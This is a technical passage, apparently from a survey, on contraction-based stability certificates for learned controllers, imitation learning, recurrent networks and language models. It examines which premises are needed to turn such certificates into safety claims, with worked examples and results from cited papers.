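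For linear systems this is the classical separation principle, which lets engineers design the controller and the observer separately. Gokhale and colleagues prove a nonlinear version. The physical system follows dx/dt = F(x, u) and produces measurements o = h(x), the controller computes its action as u = k(m), and the observer follows dm/dt = G(m, u, o). There are four premises:

1. If the controller received the true state, the physical system would contract at some rate c.
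2. The controller and the system's response to its actions both have finite Lipschitz constants, whose product is ℓ.
3. When the estimate is correct, the observer follows the true dynamics: G(x, u, h(x)) = F(x, u).
4. The observer contracts at some rate r for all actions and measurements.

Premises 3 and 4 describe a contracting observer, so the estimate converges to the true state like e^{−rt}. Acting on the estimate instead of the true state disturbs the system by at most ℓ times the estimation error, and premise 1 makes the effect of this disturbance fade. If x* is the resting point and c and r differ, the result is

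‖x(t) − x*‖ ≤ e^{−ct}‖x(0) − x*‖ + ℓ‖m(0) − x(0)‖(e^{−rt} − e^{−ct})/(c − r)

The theorem sets no upper limit on ℓ, and the physical system may be unstable without control. But a large ℓ can cause a large overshoot. With c = 1, r = 2 and ℓ = 10, an initial estimation error of 1 can push a system 2.5 units away from its resting point before it returns. The theorem guarantees that the joined system converges to one resting point, but the system need not be contracting, which is a stronger property.

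Premise 3 is hard for a learned model to satisfy because its predictions are never exact. Gokhale and colleagues also cover designs based on a slightly wrong parameter. The errors then settle within a bound proportional to the parameter error, provided that the parameter error changes the observer's predictions by a limited amount at every state. The convergence theorem for recurrent observers cannot establish the other premises, because it covers only physical systems that receive no control inputs.

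### Imitating an expert in a stable system

Many robot policies learn by imitation. A network learns to reproduce an expert's actions from recordings of the expert controlling the robot. This is called behaviour cloning when it uses ordinary supervised learning. If the system is stable under the expert, one might expect the network's small mistakes to act like small disturbances and fade.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this expectation can be badly wrong. They assume the system has incremental ISS with an exponential rate, both without control and under the expert's control. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The imitator learns only from the recordings and does not know the dynamics. Its policy must be smooth and depend only on the current state, and any randomness in it must have the same distribution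 in every state.

Let ε be the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's data, and H the number of steps. For every training method that produces such a policy, there is a system in the family on which the policy's error in operation is at least a constant times 1.05^H ε, up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy may vary. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The theorem restricts only the finished policy, so it also applies to offline reinforcement learning.

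At the core of the proof are two linear systems with two state variables each. For one choice of their parameter, these are:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x_1 without control | 1.4x_1 + 0.6x_2 | −0.9x_1 + 0.6x_2 |
| Next x_2 without control | −0.6x_1 + 0.2x_2 | 0.2x_2 |
| Expert adds to x_1 | −1.4x_1 − 0.6x_2 | 0.9x_1 − 0.6x_2 |
| Expert adds to x_2 | 0.6x_1 | 0 |

Both systems are stable without control, since their largest eigenvalues have magnitudes of 0.8 and 0.9. Each system's expert sets x_1 to zero in a single step and multiplies x_2 by 0.2. In the relevant demonstrations x_1 is always zero, so the two experts act identically, and it is impossible to tell from the recordings which system produced them.

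An imitator that copies the visible behaviour adds ax_1 − 0.6x_2 to x_1, where a is a guess. Each step then multiplies an error in x_1 by 1.4 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.9 in system 2. These factors differ by 2.3, so they cannot both be below 1 in magnitude. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the error grow by 15% per step in either system, or 100-fold in 33 steps.

Applying no control would have been safe because System 1 is stable on its own. That stability depends on x_2 counteracting x_1, and the term −0.6x_2 that the imitator copied cancels this effect.

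The imitator must also make an initial error in x_1, so half of the demonstrations start in a second region, where the correct action is a nonlinear function that no learner can recover exactly from finitely many examples. There, the expert's action takes the state exactly to zero, while the imitator's leaves a small error in x_1. A smooth policy is almost linear near zero, so the argument about a applies to it.

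The imitator's own loop has to be stable. If this loop is incrementally stable with overshoot constant C and rate ρ, and the policy has Lipschitz constant L, then Simchowitz and colleagues show that the error in operation is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the total error on the expert's data. This factor does not grow with H. A designer who knew the dynamics could allow only policies that stabilise them, but the recordings do not provide this knowledge.

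In an experiment on a nonlinear system built this way, behaviour cloning's error in operation rose during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Over long runs, even random actions did better than the learned policies, because the system is stable when left alone. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better than plain cloning. Executing its actions in chunks improved it further and avoided exponential growth. The experiment confirms that ordinary training can fail in this way, but the system was deliberately hard, so the result is not evidence of how often real tasks cause this failure.

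If the system may be unstable without control, the lower bound grows like 2^H, where H is the number of steps, and it applies to every imitator, including those with memory or unrestricted randomness. The proof requires at least 8 ln(2H) state variables, which is 43 for 100 steps.

### Ways round the lower bound

For systems that are stable without control, a less simple policy can help. Simchowitz and colleagues explain this with a single variable whose dynamics have an unknown sign, for example x_{t+1} = ±1.1x_t + u_t. A smooth policy u = ax fails for at least one of the signs, but other policies succeed:

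- A policy with memory can work out the sign from the first step and then cancel the growth.
- A policy that alternates between u = 1.1x and u = −1.1x sets x to zero as soon as it reaches the right one.
- A non-smooth policy can choose between these two actions according to the size of x. The error then never exceeds about five times its initial size.
- A random policy can pick one of the two at each step with equal probability. The right choice sets x to zero, and the wrong one multiplies it by 2.2.

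The random policy has a low average error if the error counted for a failure is capped. After ten steps, x is nonzero in only about one run in 1,000, but in that run it has grown about 2,700-fold. Whether this is acceptable depends on what such a run could damage.

Action chunking is more practical. The policy plans several actions at once and executes them without observing the state in between. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback. This benefit is separate from the usual reasons for chunking, which are better planning and tolerance of slow computation.

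The two linear systems show why chunk length matters. If each chunk copies the expert's response to x_2 and ignores x_1, an error in x_1 in system 1 is multiplied by 1.17 over a chunk of 8 steps, by 0.91 over 10 steps and by 0.18 over 20. The error shrinks only if the chunk is long enough for the system's own overshoot to die down. The disadvantage of a long chunk is that the policy cannot react to a gust or a slipping object until the chunk ends.

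Robots often meet the stability condition because the policy only outputs target positions, which a fast low-level controller tracks. The system that the policy controls is therefore the robot together with this controller, and that combined system is stable.

Better data can help even when the system is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states have a smooth, sufficiently spread-out distribution and the training error is small enough, the error of plain behaviour cloning grows at most in proportion to H. One way to get such data is to add noise to the expert's actions and record the corrections. In the two-system example, a small push in x_1 would immediately show whether the expert responds with −1.4x_1 or 0.9x_1.

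Zhang and colleagues show that noise of a fixed size, equal in all action directions, is enough to avoid further rounds of correction by the expert. On a simulated running robot, this noise worked about as well as methods that require such rounds. On a real robot, the noise must be small enough for the expert to keep the system safe.

### Training a policy towards contraction

Another approach is to look for a metric in which the whole loop contracts. A control contraction metric does this before the controller exists. Errors in directions that the actuators cannot influence must shrink by themselves, and the controller has to make the others shrink. If J is the Jacobian of the loop in continuous time, the condition on the finished controller is

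dM/dt + MJ + JᵀM ⪯ −2λM

The system then converges to any reference path it can physically follow, at rate λ.

Computing these metrics exactly is slow for large systems. An earlier method, C3M, trains one network to output the metric and another as the controller, penalising violations of the condition at sampled states. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran, 2025) also learns the metric, but uses it to define a reward. If D is the distance from the reference path in the metric, the reward at each step is 1/(1 + D²). PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then trains the policy to maximise the total reward, so the policy may allow a small error now to avoid a larger one later.

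They prove that an optimal policy brings the tracking error to zero if some contracting policy exists. A short argument shows why. Let the cost at each step be C = 1 − reward, and let V be the lowest possible total cost from the current state, with later costs discounted by d per step. Suppose that some policy reduces C to at most q times its value at every step, with q below 1. That policy's total cost is at most C/(1 − dq), so V is no larger. Since V is the present cost plus d times the next V,

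V_next = (V − C)/d ≤ qV

V is therefore a Lyapunov function for the optimal policy.

A second theorem guarantees that the error decreases exponentially from the first step, but only if d is small. At ten actions per second and the target rate of λ = 0.5, d would have to be below about 0.11, whereas the experiments used 0.99. The argument above still applies at 0.99, but it allows the cost to rise about tenfold before it falls. Both theorems also assume an exactly optimal policy, which training does not guarantee.

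A third theorem is meant to cover errors in the learned dynamics. As printed, it bounds the square root of the summed squared errors, divided by the number of steps. This quantity goes to zero as the number of steps grows, for any bounded error, so the bound does not show how well the policy tracks.

The empirical results are better. The table gives the accumulated tracking error in simulation, where lower is better:

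| System (number of state variables) | Learned metric as reward | PPO with ordinary distance | C3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car (4) | 1.07 | 1.56 | 1.06 |
| Planar aircraft (6) | 7.49 | 12.7 | 29.6 |
| Landing drone (6) | 2.47 | 2.64 | 2.63 |
| Quadrotor (10) | 5.55 | 5.84 | 6.97 |

The comparison with PPO isolates the effect of the metric. The effect is clear for the car and the planar aircraft, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap for the other two systems. Cho and colleagues also tested the policies on a small wheeled robot, running it five times along one path. The new method had the lowest error, while C3M failed to follow the path and PPO jittered.

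### Recurrent equilibrium networks in the loop

A network can also improve an existing controller without creating a new feedback loop. In the Youla construction, the engineer starts with a controller that already stabilises the system and an observer that predicts each measurement. The network receives the difference between measurement and prediction and adds its output to the controller's action. Barbara and colleagues extend this construction to nonlinear systems with disturbances and incomplete measurements.

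Suppose that x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t + d_t, where d_t is now a disturbance, and that the action u_t is −0.6x_t plus the network's output n_t. The model predicts that the next state will be 0.5x_t + n_t, so the surprise, which is the actual next state minus the prediction, is d_t. Because n_t cancels in this subtraction, the network's output cannot feed back into its input. Any contracting REN with a finite gain therefore leaves the system stable.

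Model error restores the feedback loop through the network. If the true growth factor is 1.2 instead of the modeled 1.1, the surprise becomes 0.1x_t + d_t. The gain from n to x is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so the small-gain condition requires the network's gain to be below 4. With a growth factor of 1.3, the limit falls to 1.5. A REN can meet such a limit by construction, but choosing the limit requires a bound on the model error.

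Even with a correct model, contraction does not always carry over to the whole loop. Barbara and colleagues prove that it does if the system is linear or the controller receives its full state. Contraction can be lost if the system is nonlinear, its measurements are incomplete, and its disturbances are unknown. The loop then still contracts in its response to known inputs, and unknown disturbances have a bounded effect, but two slightly different disturbances may not have similar effects.

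Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, used this design for a 0.72 kg quadrotor. A REN with 32 states and 256 neurons adjusts the acceleration command from a conventional position controller. They compared it with the conventional controller alone and with model predictive control, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. They simulated 30 flights for each controller in each condition. With a sideways force of 15 N, about twice the drone's weight, the REN version crashed once, the conventional controller twice and the predictive controller eight times. With 30% extra mass, the counts were zero, two and three.

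On a real drone in strong wind, the REN version followed a racing course more closely than either alternative. The paper describes its guarantees as universal, but the proof assumes an exact model and full knowledge of the state. The paper acknowledges that a model error lets the network's output feed back, which could destabilise the drone unless the network's Lipschitz constant is limited. There was one crash in the tests, and the proof does not cover every condition tested.

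Schulze and colleagues have no proof for the closed loop of their robot arm, but they do have hardware results. They compared their gain-limited REN with an LSTM behind the same input filter, in a task that involved picking up two dumbbells. These are errors as a percentage of those of a controller without a learned model:

| | REN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Position error, no added disturbance | 78% | 45% |
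| Velocity error, no added disturbance | 88% | 149% |
| Velocity error, oscillating disturbance | 116% | 665% |

The LSTM reached its target positions more accurately in the undisturbed test, but its motion was rougher, and the disturbance made it much worse. The REN had both contraction and a gain limit, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

### When generated text becomes the next input

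A language model receives its own generated tokens as input. Once an error in the latent state changes a sampled token, the runs with and without the error no longer share inputs, so the contraction bound no longer applies.

How soon this happens depends on the error in the scores from which the model computes its token probabilities. If no score is off by more than η, and the random draws in the two runs match as closely as possible, the chance that the next tokens differ is at most η/2. Suppose that the state contracts and that the scores change by at most L_y per unit of distance between states. After a single error e_0, the chance that the two texts ever differ is at most

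L_y K e_0 / (2(1 − α))

With L_y K e_0 = 0.01 and α = 0.9, this limit is 5%, so contraction helps prevent the first different token. But if rounding adds a new error at every step and keeps the scores off by up to 0.01, the limit is 0.5% per token, which allows the texts to separate after 200 tokens on average. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, an arbitrarily small error can change the choice when two scores are nearly tied.

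In a small example, h_{t+1} = 0.5h_t + s_t, where the token s_t is 1 if h_t is positive and −1 otherwise. If two runs have the same tokens, the difference between their states halves at every step. But runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 produce opposite tokens forever, and their states approach 2 and −2. Runs that start at 1.8 and 1.9 produce the same tokens and converge. Choosing a token is a form of rounding, so a small difference in state affects the text only if it changes the token.

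This rounding also makes imitation easier with text than with continuous actions. If a model has at most a 0.0001 probability of departing from a deterministic expert's text at each token, it has at least a 90% chance of matching that text for 1,000 tokens. With continuous actions, an imitator almost never matches the expert exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues note that for discrete choices the error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, and that in some settings a suitable training loss removes this growth. These results limit the average accumulated error, but they do not guarantee that the model will recover after a particular wrong token.

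Incremental ISS still limits the distance between two runs after their tokens differ, but the limit now depends on the difference between the tokens rather than the size of the original error. The consequences depend on the task, since swapping in a synonym may be harmless but changing one character of a file name can make a command delete the wrong file.

If two runs diverge and later read the same long document, contraction can bring their recurrent states back together. But an agent's later inputs often depend on its earlier actions. Two runs that issue different commands receive different results, and they may never share a long enough stretch of input to converge.

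## From a stability certificate to a safety claim

A safety claim is a claim that a particular harm will not happen. Deriving one from a stability certificate, which limits the distance between two states, requires several further premises. Any of these can fail even though the theorem behind the certificate is true.

### What counts as a safety property

"Safety property" has an exact meaning in computer science, which Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, trace to Leslie Lamport. A run is an infinite sequence of states, and a property is a set of runs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, call a property a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which every possible continuation also violates it. "The drone never hits a wall" is a safety property because any violating run includes a step at which the drone hits a wall,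 and no later step can change that. "The drone eventually lands" is instead a liveness property, meaning that every finite opening stretch has some continuation that satisfies it, because the drone could still land after any finite flight.

"Errors eventually vanish" is a liveness property of a pair of runs. No finite record can refute it, because runs that are far apart after a million steps could still converge later. A finite record also can't refute a claim of contraction with unstated constants, since a large enough K fits any such record. If the claim specifies K = 3 and α = 0.9, a single step t at which the distance exceeds 3 × 0.9^t times its initial value refutes it. This explicit bound still implies that errors eventually vanish.

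Contraction compares two runs, so it is not a property of a single run. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on sets of runs hyperproperties. Many of their examples come from computer security, such as the rule that secret inputs must not affect what the public sees, which can be tested only by comparing runs. For contraction, it is enough to run two copies on the same inputs and treat their joint state as one state, so that the original definition applies again.

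### The argument

Let the harm be that the state enters some hazardous set, and let m be a safety margin. The argument needs six premises:

1. The certificate is valid: in a stated region, distances obey the bound with the stated K and α.
2. The runs stay in that region.
3. K and α are good enough for the margin and the time available.
4. The program that runs computes the update that the certificate covers, apart from small errors counted in ε.
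5. The model predicts the real system's next state to within ε.
6. The nominal run stays more than m away from the hazardous set.

If e_0 is the initial error, the error at step t is at most

K [α^t e_0 + (1 − α^t) ε/(1 − α)]

The bracketed term is a weighted average of e_0 and ε/(1 − α), so the error never exceeds K times the larger of the two. With K = 3, α = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and e_0 = 0.15, the error stays below 0.45. If the nominal run stays at least 0.5 away from every hazard, the perturbed run never reaches one. If a premise fails, the system may still be safe, but we can no longer use this argument to prove it.

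### Checking a learned metric

For a recurrent equilibrium network, or a tanh network with a constant metric, checking the certificate means checking that one matrix is positive definite. Robots and other physical systems often need a state-dependent metric, and researchers increasingly train a neural network to supply it. The network outputs a matrix Θ(x) at each state x, and the metric is

M(x) = Θ(x)ᵀΘ(x) + aI

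with a > 0, which makes it positive definite for any weights. Training then penalises violations of the contraction inequality at sampled states. A loss of zero covers only the samples, so the obvious objection is that the inequality may fail between them.

The response that takes the least compute is to search for such failures by gradient ascent and add them to the training data. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train this way in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. Because the search can miss failures, they finish with α,β-CROWN, a program that verifies neural networks. It computes a linear lower bound on a function over a box of states. If the bound is not high enough to prove the claim, the program splits the box and computes a new bound on each piece.

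Their condition directly compares the next states of two nearby points and needs no Jacobian, so it also covers controllers with ReLU activations. General-purpose logic solvers scale worse on the usual matrix form, because a standard way of checking one matrix inequality involves up to 2ⁿ − 1 determinants for n state variables (3 for two variables, 1,023 for ten).

Interval methods compute lower and upper bounds for every layer of the network and every term of the inequality. They are fast but pessimistic because they treat repeated variables as unrelated, as with the Mamba cell. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, they place x − x between −1 and 1. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) reduces the pessimism by dividing the region into small boxes. Its final step replaces the off-diagonal entries of the contraction matrix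 with upper bounds on their magnitudes, so the method can reject a valid metric however small the boxes are.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, improve both steps. They rearrange the inequality so that fewer variables repeat. In a one-dimensional example, the inequality holds if a certain quantity is never positive. The standard form bounds this quantity between −5.75 and 1.5, which is inconclusive, while the rearranged form bounds it between −5 and 0, which proves the inequality. They also find the worst matrix within the interval limits exactly, by testing 2ⁿ corners instead of 2^(n²), where n is the number of state variables. For n = 10, that is 1,024 corners instead of more than 10^30.

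Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, studies why valid metrics fail their checks. Let s(x) be a measure of the inequality that is negative where the inequality holds with a margin. Suppose s changes by at most L_s per unit of distance and every state lies within τ of a grid point. If s is at most −L_s τ at every grid point, the inequality holds everywhere. On a grid of 121 × 121 points, training usually stopped once the samples met a training margin smaller than L_s τ, and 19 of 20 runs ended without a certificate. Raising the training margin to match made the metric vary more steeply, which raised the required margin again, and all 20 runs failed. On a grid of 2,001 × 2,001 points, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

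These are some of the sizes reached so far:

| Work | State variables | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harapanahalli and colleagues, quadrotor | 10 | Whole box certified | 644 s, including training |
| Li and colleagues, power system | 2 | 100% of the target region | 62 s to verify |
| Li and colleagues, pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 88.6% of the target region | 5.8 hours to verify |
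| Preciado, neural metric | 2 | 13 of 20 training runs certified | 64 million grid points, about 11 s per check |
| Preciado, polynomial metric | 3 | 11 of 20 training runs certified | About 10,000 boxes |

The networks are small too. The quadrotor's controller and metric each have two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and Preciado's neural metric has six hidden neurons. If the ratio measured in two dimensions stayed the same, Preciado's uniform grid would need about 2.4 × 10^11 points in four dimensions and 4.1 × 10^17 in six. Splitting only the difficult boxes is much faster on easy problems (0.1 seconds instead of 3 for one metric), but it can still take exponentially many boxes. The corner test also grows exponentially, and would need about 4 × 10^22 corners per box for the 75 states of the F-16 model.

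A constant metric is worth trying first. The diagonal matrix with entries 12 and 1 certifies Preciado's polynomial benchmark with no training. But the constant metric that Li and colleagues tried on the pendulum with a neural controller certified no useful region.

The verifier could also be wrong. Preciado's program rounds every bound in the direction that makes a check harder to pass, so rounding errors cannot turn a failure into a pass. In the power-system experiments, it also repeats the successful checks separately from training.

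### Staying inside the certified region

Preciado's polynomial benchmark shows how a run can leave a region in which the inequality holds everywhere. The system is

dx_1/dt = −x_1

dx_2/dt = −x_2 + x_1²

and the certified region is the square where both variables lie between −2 and 2. A run that starts at the corner (2, 2) leaves through the top, reaches x_2 = 2.25 and re-enters after about 0.7 time units. The certificate is silent about that interval. Keeping both runs inside would not be enough either, because, as Preciado notes, the runs between them must stay inside too.

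Some of Harapanahalli and colleagues' simulated quadrotor flights also left the certified box. The controller brought them back, perhaps because pessimistic bounds made it more robust than the proof requires, but this recovery was observed in simulation and is not guaranteed by the proof.

Their theorem avoids the problem by requiring a tube around the reference path to lie inside the box. Measuring that tube exactly is hard, so they offer a simpler test. If every state within ordinary distance r of the path is inside the box, the guarantee covers starting errors up to r√(a/b), where a and b are the lower and upper limits on the metric. Here a = 1 and b = 50, so the guarantee covers errors up to about r/7. The box allows a tilt of 22.5 degrees, or 0.39 radians, so r can be at most 0.39 for level flight. The guaranteed starting error is then at most 0.056, although the box extends 10 units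 in each direction in position. A more exact calculation might allow a larger starting error.

The best reply is to first find a region that no run can leave, and then look for a metric. Li and colleagues do this with a Lyapunov function V. If V never rises, a run that starts where V is below some level stays there. Preciado uses the energy of the power system in the same way. For a tanh network, the cube of possible states is already such a region. Where no such region is available, a monitor can check whether the state has left the certified region, since any exit happens at a finite time. It can then hand over to a simpler controller, which needs its own safety argument.

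### Enough recovery in the time available

The quadrotor's certified rate is 0.1 per unit of time, and K is at most √50, or about 7.1. If the unit is a second, the bound on an error takes almost 20 seconds to fall to the error's initial size and about 43 seconds to fall to a tenth of it. A drone flying between buildings needs to recover sooner. It may well do so, because the bound covers the worst case, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

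Davydov's analysis, as written, sets the contraction rate to zero. Passing the check then shows only that distances between trajectories never grow, so repeated small errors can still add up without limit. Davydov notes that the method works equally well for a positive rate.

If a check passes with a margin, the true rate is higher than the requested one. Preciado proves that a margin of η in the continuous-time inequality adds η/(2b) to the rate. The gain can be modest. For a damped pendulum, it raised the certified rate from 0.2 to 0.222. The certified bounds for Mamba are much looser, hundreds of thousands of times too large even for one block.

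Slow contraction also matters when no error has occurred. When the input changes, the model's resting point moves and the state lags behind it. Bullo and colleagues show that if a system contracts at rate c and its update speed changes by at most ℓ per unit of input, the long-run lag is at most ℓ/c² times the speed at which the input changes. With ℓ = 1 and an input that drifts by 0.01 per second, the bound is 0.01 for c = 1 and 1 for c = 0.1. An engineer cannot simply raise c to reduce the lag, because the model would then forget past inputs sooner.

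### The model that actually runs

A proof about exact arithmetic does not automatically apply to a rounded model. For example, the update h_{t+1} = 0.9h_t is contracting in exact arithmetic, but not when we round each result to the nearest multiple of 0.1. A state of 0.4 becomes 0.36 and rounds back to 0.4, while a state of 0 stays at 0, so the two runs remain 0.4 apart forever.

The tube bound still holds under rounding. Each rounding moves the state by at most 0.05, so the rounded run stays within 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5 of the exact run once the starting error has faded. Coarser weights can be handled the same way. If quantisation changes the next state by at most ε everywhere in the region, we can use ε as the per-step error in the bound and keep the original certificate for the exact model.

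The bound is useful only if the relative rounding error is much smaller than 1 − α. In bf16, rounding to nearest can change a number by 0.2% to 0.4% of its value. For a component that keeps 99.9% of its state per step, the bound on accumulated error is two to four times the size of the component. In 32-bit arithmetic, the bound is less than 0.01% of the component's size.

An analysis of rounding also misses differences between the code and the theory, such as the input term in Mamba's released code. It is best to certify the update that the deployed code computes, and then compare the code's outputs with those of the analysed function on many inputs. This comparison can find discrepancies, but it bounds ε only for the inputs tested.

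### The model and the world

Suppose that the real system follows x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + w_t, where w_t is what the model f gets wrong. Let D measure distance in the metric, and suppose that each w_t moves the state by at most ε in that metric. The error recursion then holds in the metric too, with α in place of the Lipschitz constant:

D(x_{t+1}, h_{t+1}) ≤ ε + αD(x_t, h_t)

If the real run is within ε/(1 − α) of the nominal run now, then at the next step it is within ε + αε/(1 − α) = ε/(1 − α). The real run therefore never leaves a tube of this radius around the nominal run. This is an invariance argument, which Alpern and Schneider describe as the standard way to prove a safety property.

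Working in the metric keeps information about the direction of model errors that is lost in K. In the two-neuron network with α = 0.61, the metric has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2. For model errors of ordinary length 0.01 in any direction, the tube extends up to 0.077 from the nominal run. If errors of this length occur only in the direction the metric weights least, the tube extends at most 0.026.

The tube follows from the size of the model's error alone, so it does not show that two runs of the real system approach each other. For example, if the model is 0.5x and the real system is 0.5x + 0.001 sin(2000x), the model is never wrong by more than 0.001, and the real run stays within 0.002 of the nominal one. But the real update has a slope of 2.5 at zero, so small differences between runs grow there.

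To carry contraction itself over to the real system, one also has to limit the slope of the error. Preciado proves that a continuous-time certificate with surplus η carries over if

η > μδ_0 + 2bδ_1

where δ_0 bounds the size of the model's error, δ_1 bounds its Jacobian, and μ measures how quickly the metric changes from state to state. For one certified metric and one kind of error, this allowed δ_0 to reach only 0.003, on a square where the state moves at speeds of up to 6. The Jacobian term used about 85% of the allowance. Sampled states still met the contraction condition when the error was four times larger, so the test is conservative.

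We can measure a model's error at the recorded states, but data alone cannot rule out a larger error between them. Preciado fitted a quadratic model to 300 noiseless measurements of the polynomial benchmark, and the typical fitting error was about 3 × 10^−15. The certified bound on the model's true error was 5 × 10^−4, about 10^11 times as large. The fitting error was measured against slopes estimated from successive positions, and those estimates are slightly wrong. Preciado needed the true equations to certify this bound. The certificate carried over to the true system, but the model error used up 95% of the surplus.

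Test data can bound the model's error over a whole region if we assume the error varies smoothly. If the error changes by at most L_w per unit of distance and every state in the region lies within r of a test point, then ε is at most the largest measured error plus L_w r, plus an allowance for sensor noise. Finitely many measurements cannot establish L_w, so it has to come from physics or engineering knowledge.

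Testing can give a weaker, statistical guarantee without that assumption. If 3,000 independent test transitions all have errors below ε, then with 95% confidence, larger errors occur in fewer than 0.1% of transitions. That still allows about one per 1,000 steps. Limiting the chance of any larger error in 1,000 steps to 1% takes about 300,000 such transitions, drawn from the same conditions as actual use. An attacker, new weather or a retrained policy changes those conditions, and actuator limits can too. A drone whose motors cannot deliver the commanded change departs from the model when it needs a large correction. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave limits on the control inputs to future work.

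Contraction makes a wrong ε less serious, because after a single error larger than ε, the run moves back towards its tube if it is still in the certified region.

### A safe nominal run

Suppose that a robot estimates its distance from a wall by averaging its previous estimate with a new sensor reading:

h_{t+1} = 0.5h_t + 0.5o_t

This update contracts with α = 0.5 and K = 1. The wall is 3 metres away, but a faulty sensor reads 5, so the estimate settles at 5. If an operator then corrects the estimate to 3, it moves to 4, 4.5 and 4.75, and after five steps it is within 7 centimetres of the wrong value. Contraction removes the correction as quickly as it would remove noise, and faster contraction would remove it sooner.

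This can happen with any contraction certificate. Take a contracting update f and shift all its states by a fixed vector b:

f_b(h, u) = f(h − b, u) + b

Every run of f_b is a run of f displaced by b, so distances between runs are the same. With the metric shifted in the same way, both updates have the same α and K. If the rest of the system reads the state as before, one model has correct beliefs and the other has beliefs that are always wrong by b, and we cannot tell which is which from the certificate.

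A stability certificate also doesn't show that a plan is safe. Harapanahalli and colleagues' controller takes the policy's action at the current state, subtracts the policy's action at the reference state and adds the planned action. Under the theorem's conditions, it follows any path that the drone's dynamics allow, and those conditions don't rule out a path through a building.

One reply is to prove correctness separately. For a contracting observer, this means showing that the true sequence of states is one of the observer's own trajectories. This no longer holds with the faulty sensor, so the proof has to cover the sensors as well as the network.

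Contraction also makes the nominal behaviour easier to test. If a simulated run keeps a margin m from every hazard, then all runs that start within m/K of it and receive the same inputs also avoid every hazard, provided that the other premises hold and no new errors arise.

Short tests can cover runs of any length because the effect of old inputs on a contracting model fades. Suppose α = 0.5 and K = 1, each step has one input between −1 and 1, and changing that input changes the next state by at most the same amount. By the truncation lemma, the last eight inputs then determine the state to within 0.01. If we test ten evenly spaced values at each step, every possible input is within 0.1 of a tested one, which adds at most 0.2 to the error in the state. So if all 10^8 eight-step tests stay more than 0.21 from any hazardous state, the model never reaches one, however long it runs and wherever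 its inputs come from.

With α = 0.9, the window grows to 66 steps and the number of tests to 10^66. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even an eight-token window can hold about 4 × 10^37 different sequences. Exhaustive testing suits small controllers with short memories. It also requires someone to specify which latent states are hazardous, which is feasible when the state encodes distance from a wall but much harder when it encodes an intention to mislead a user.
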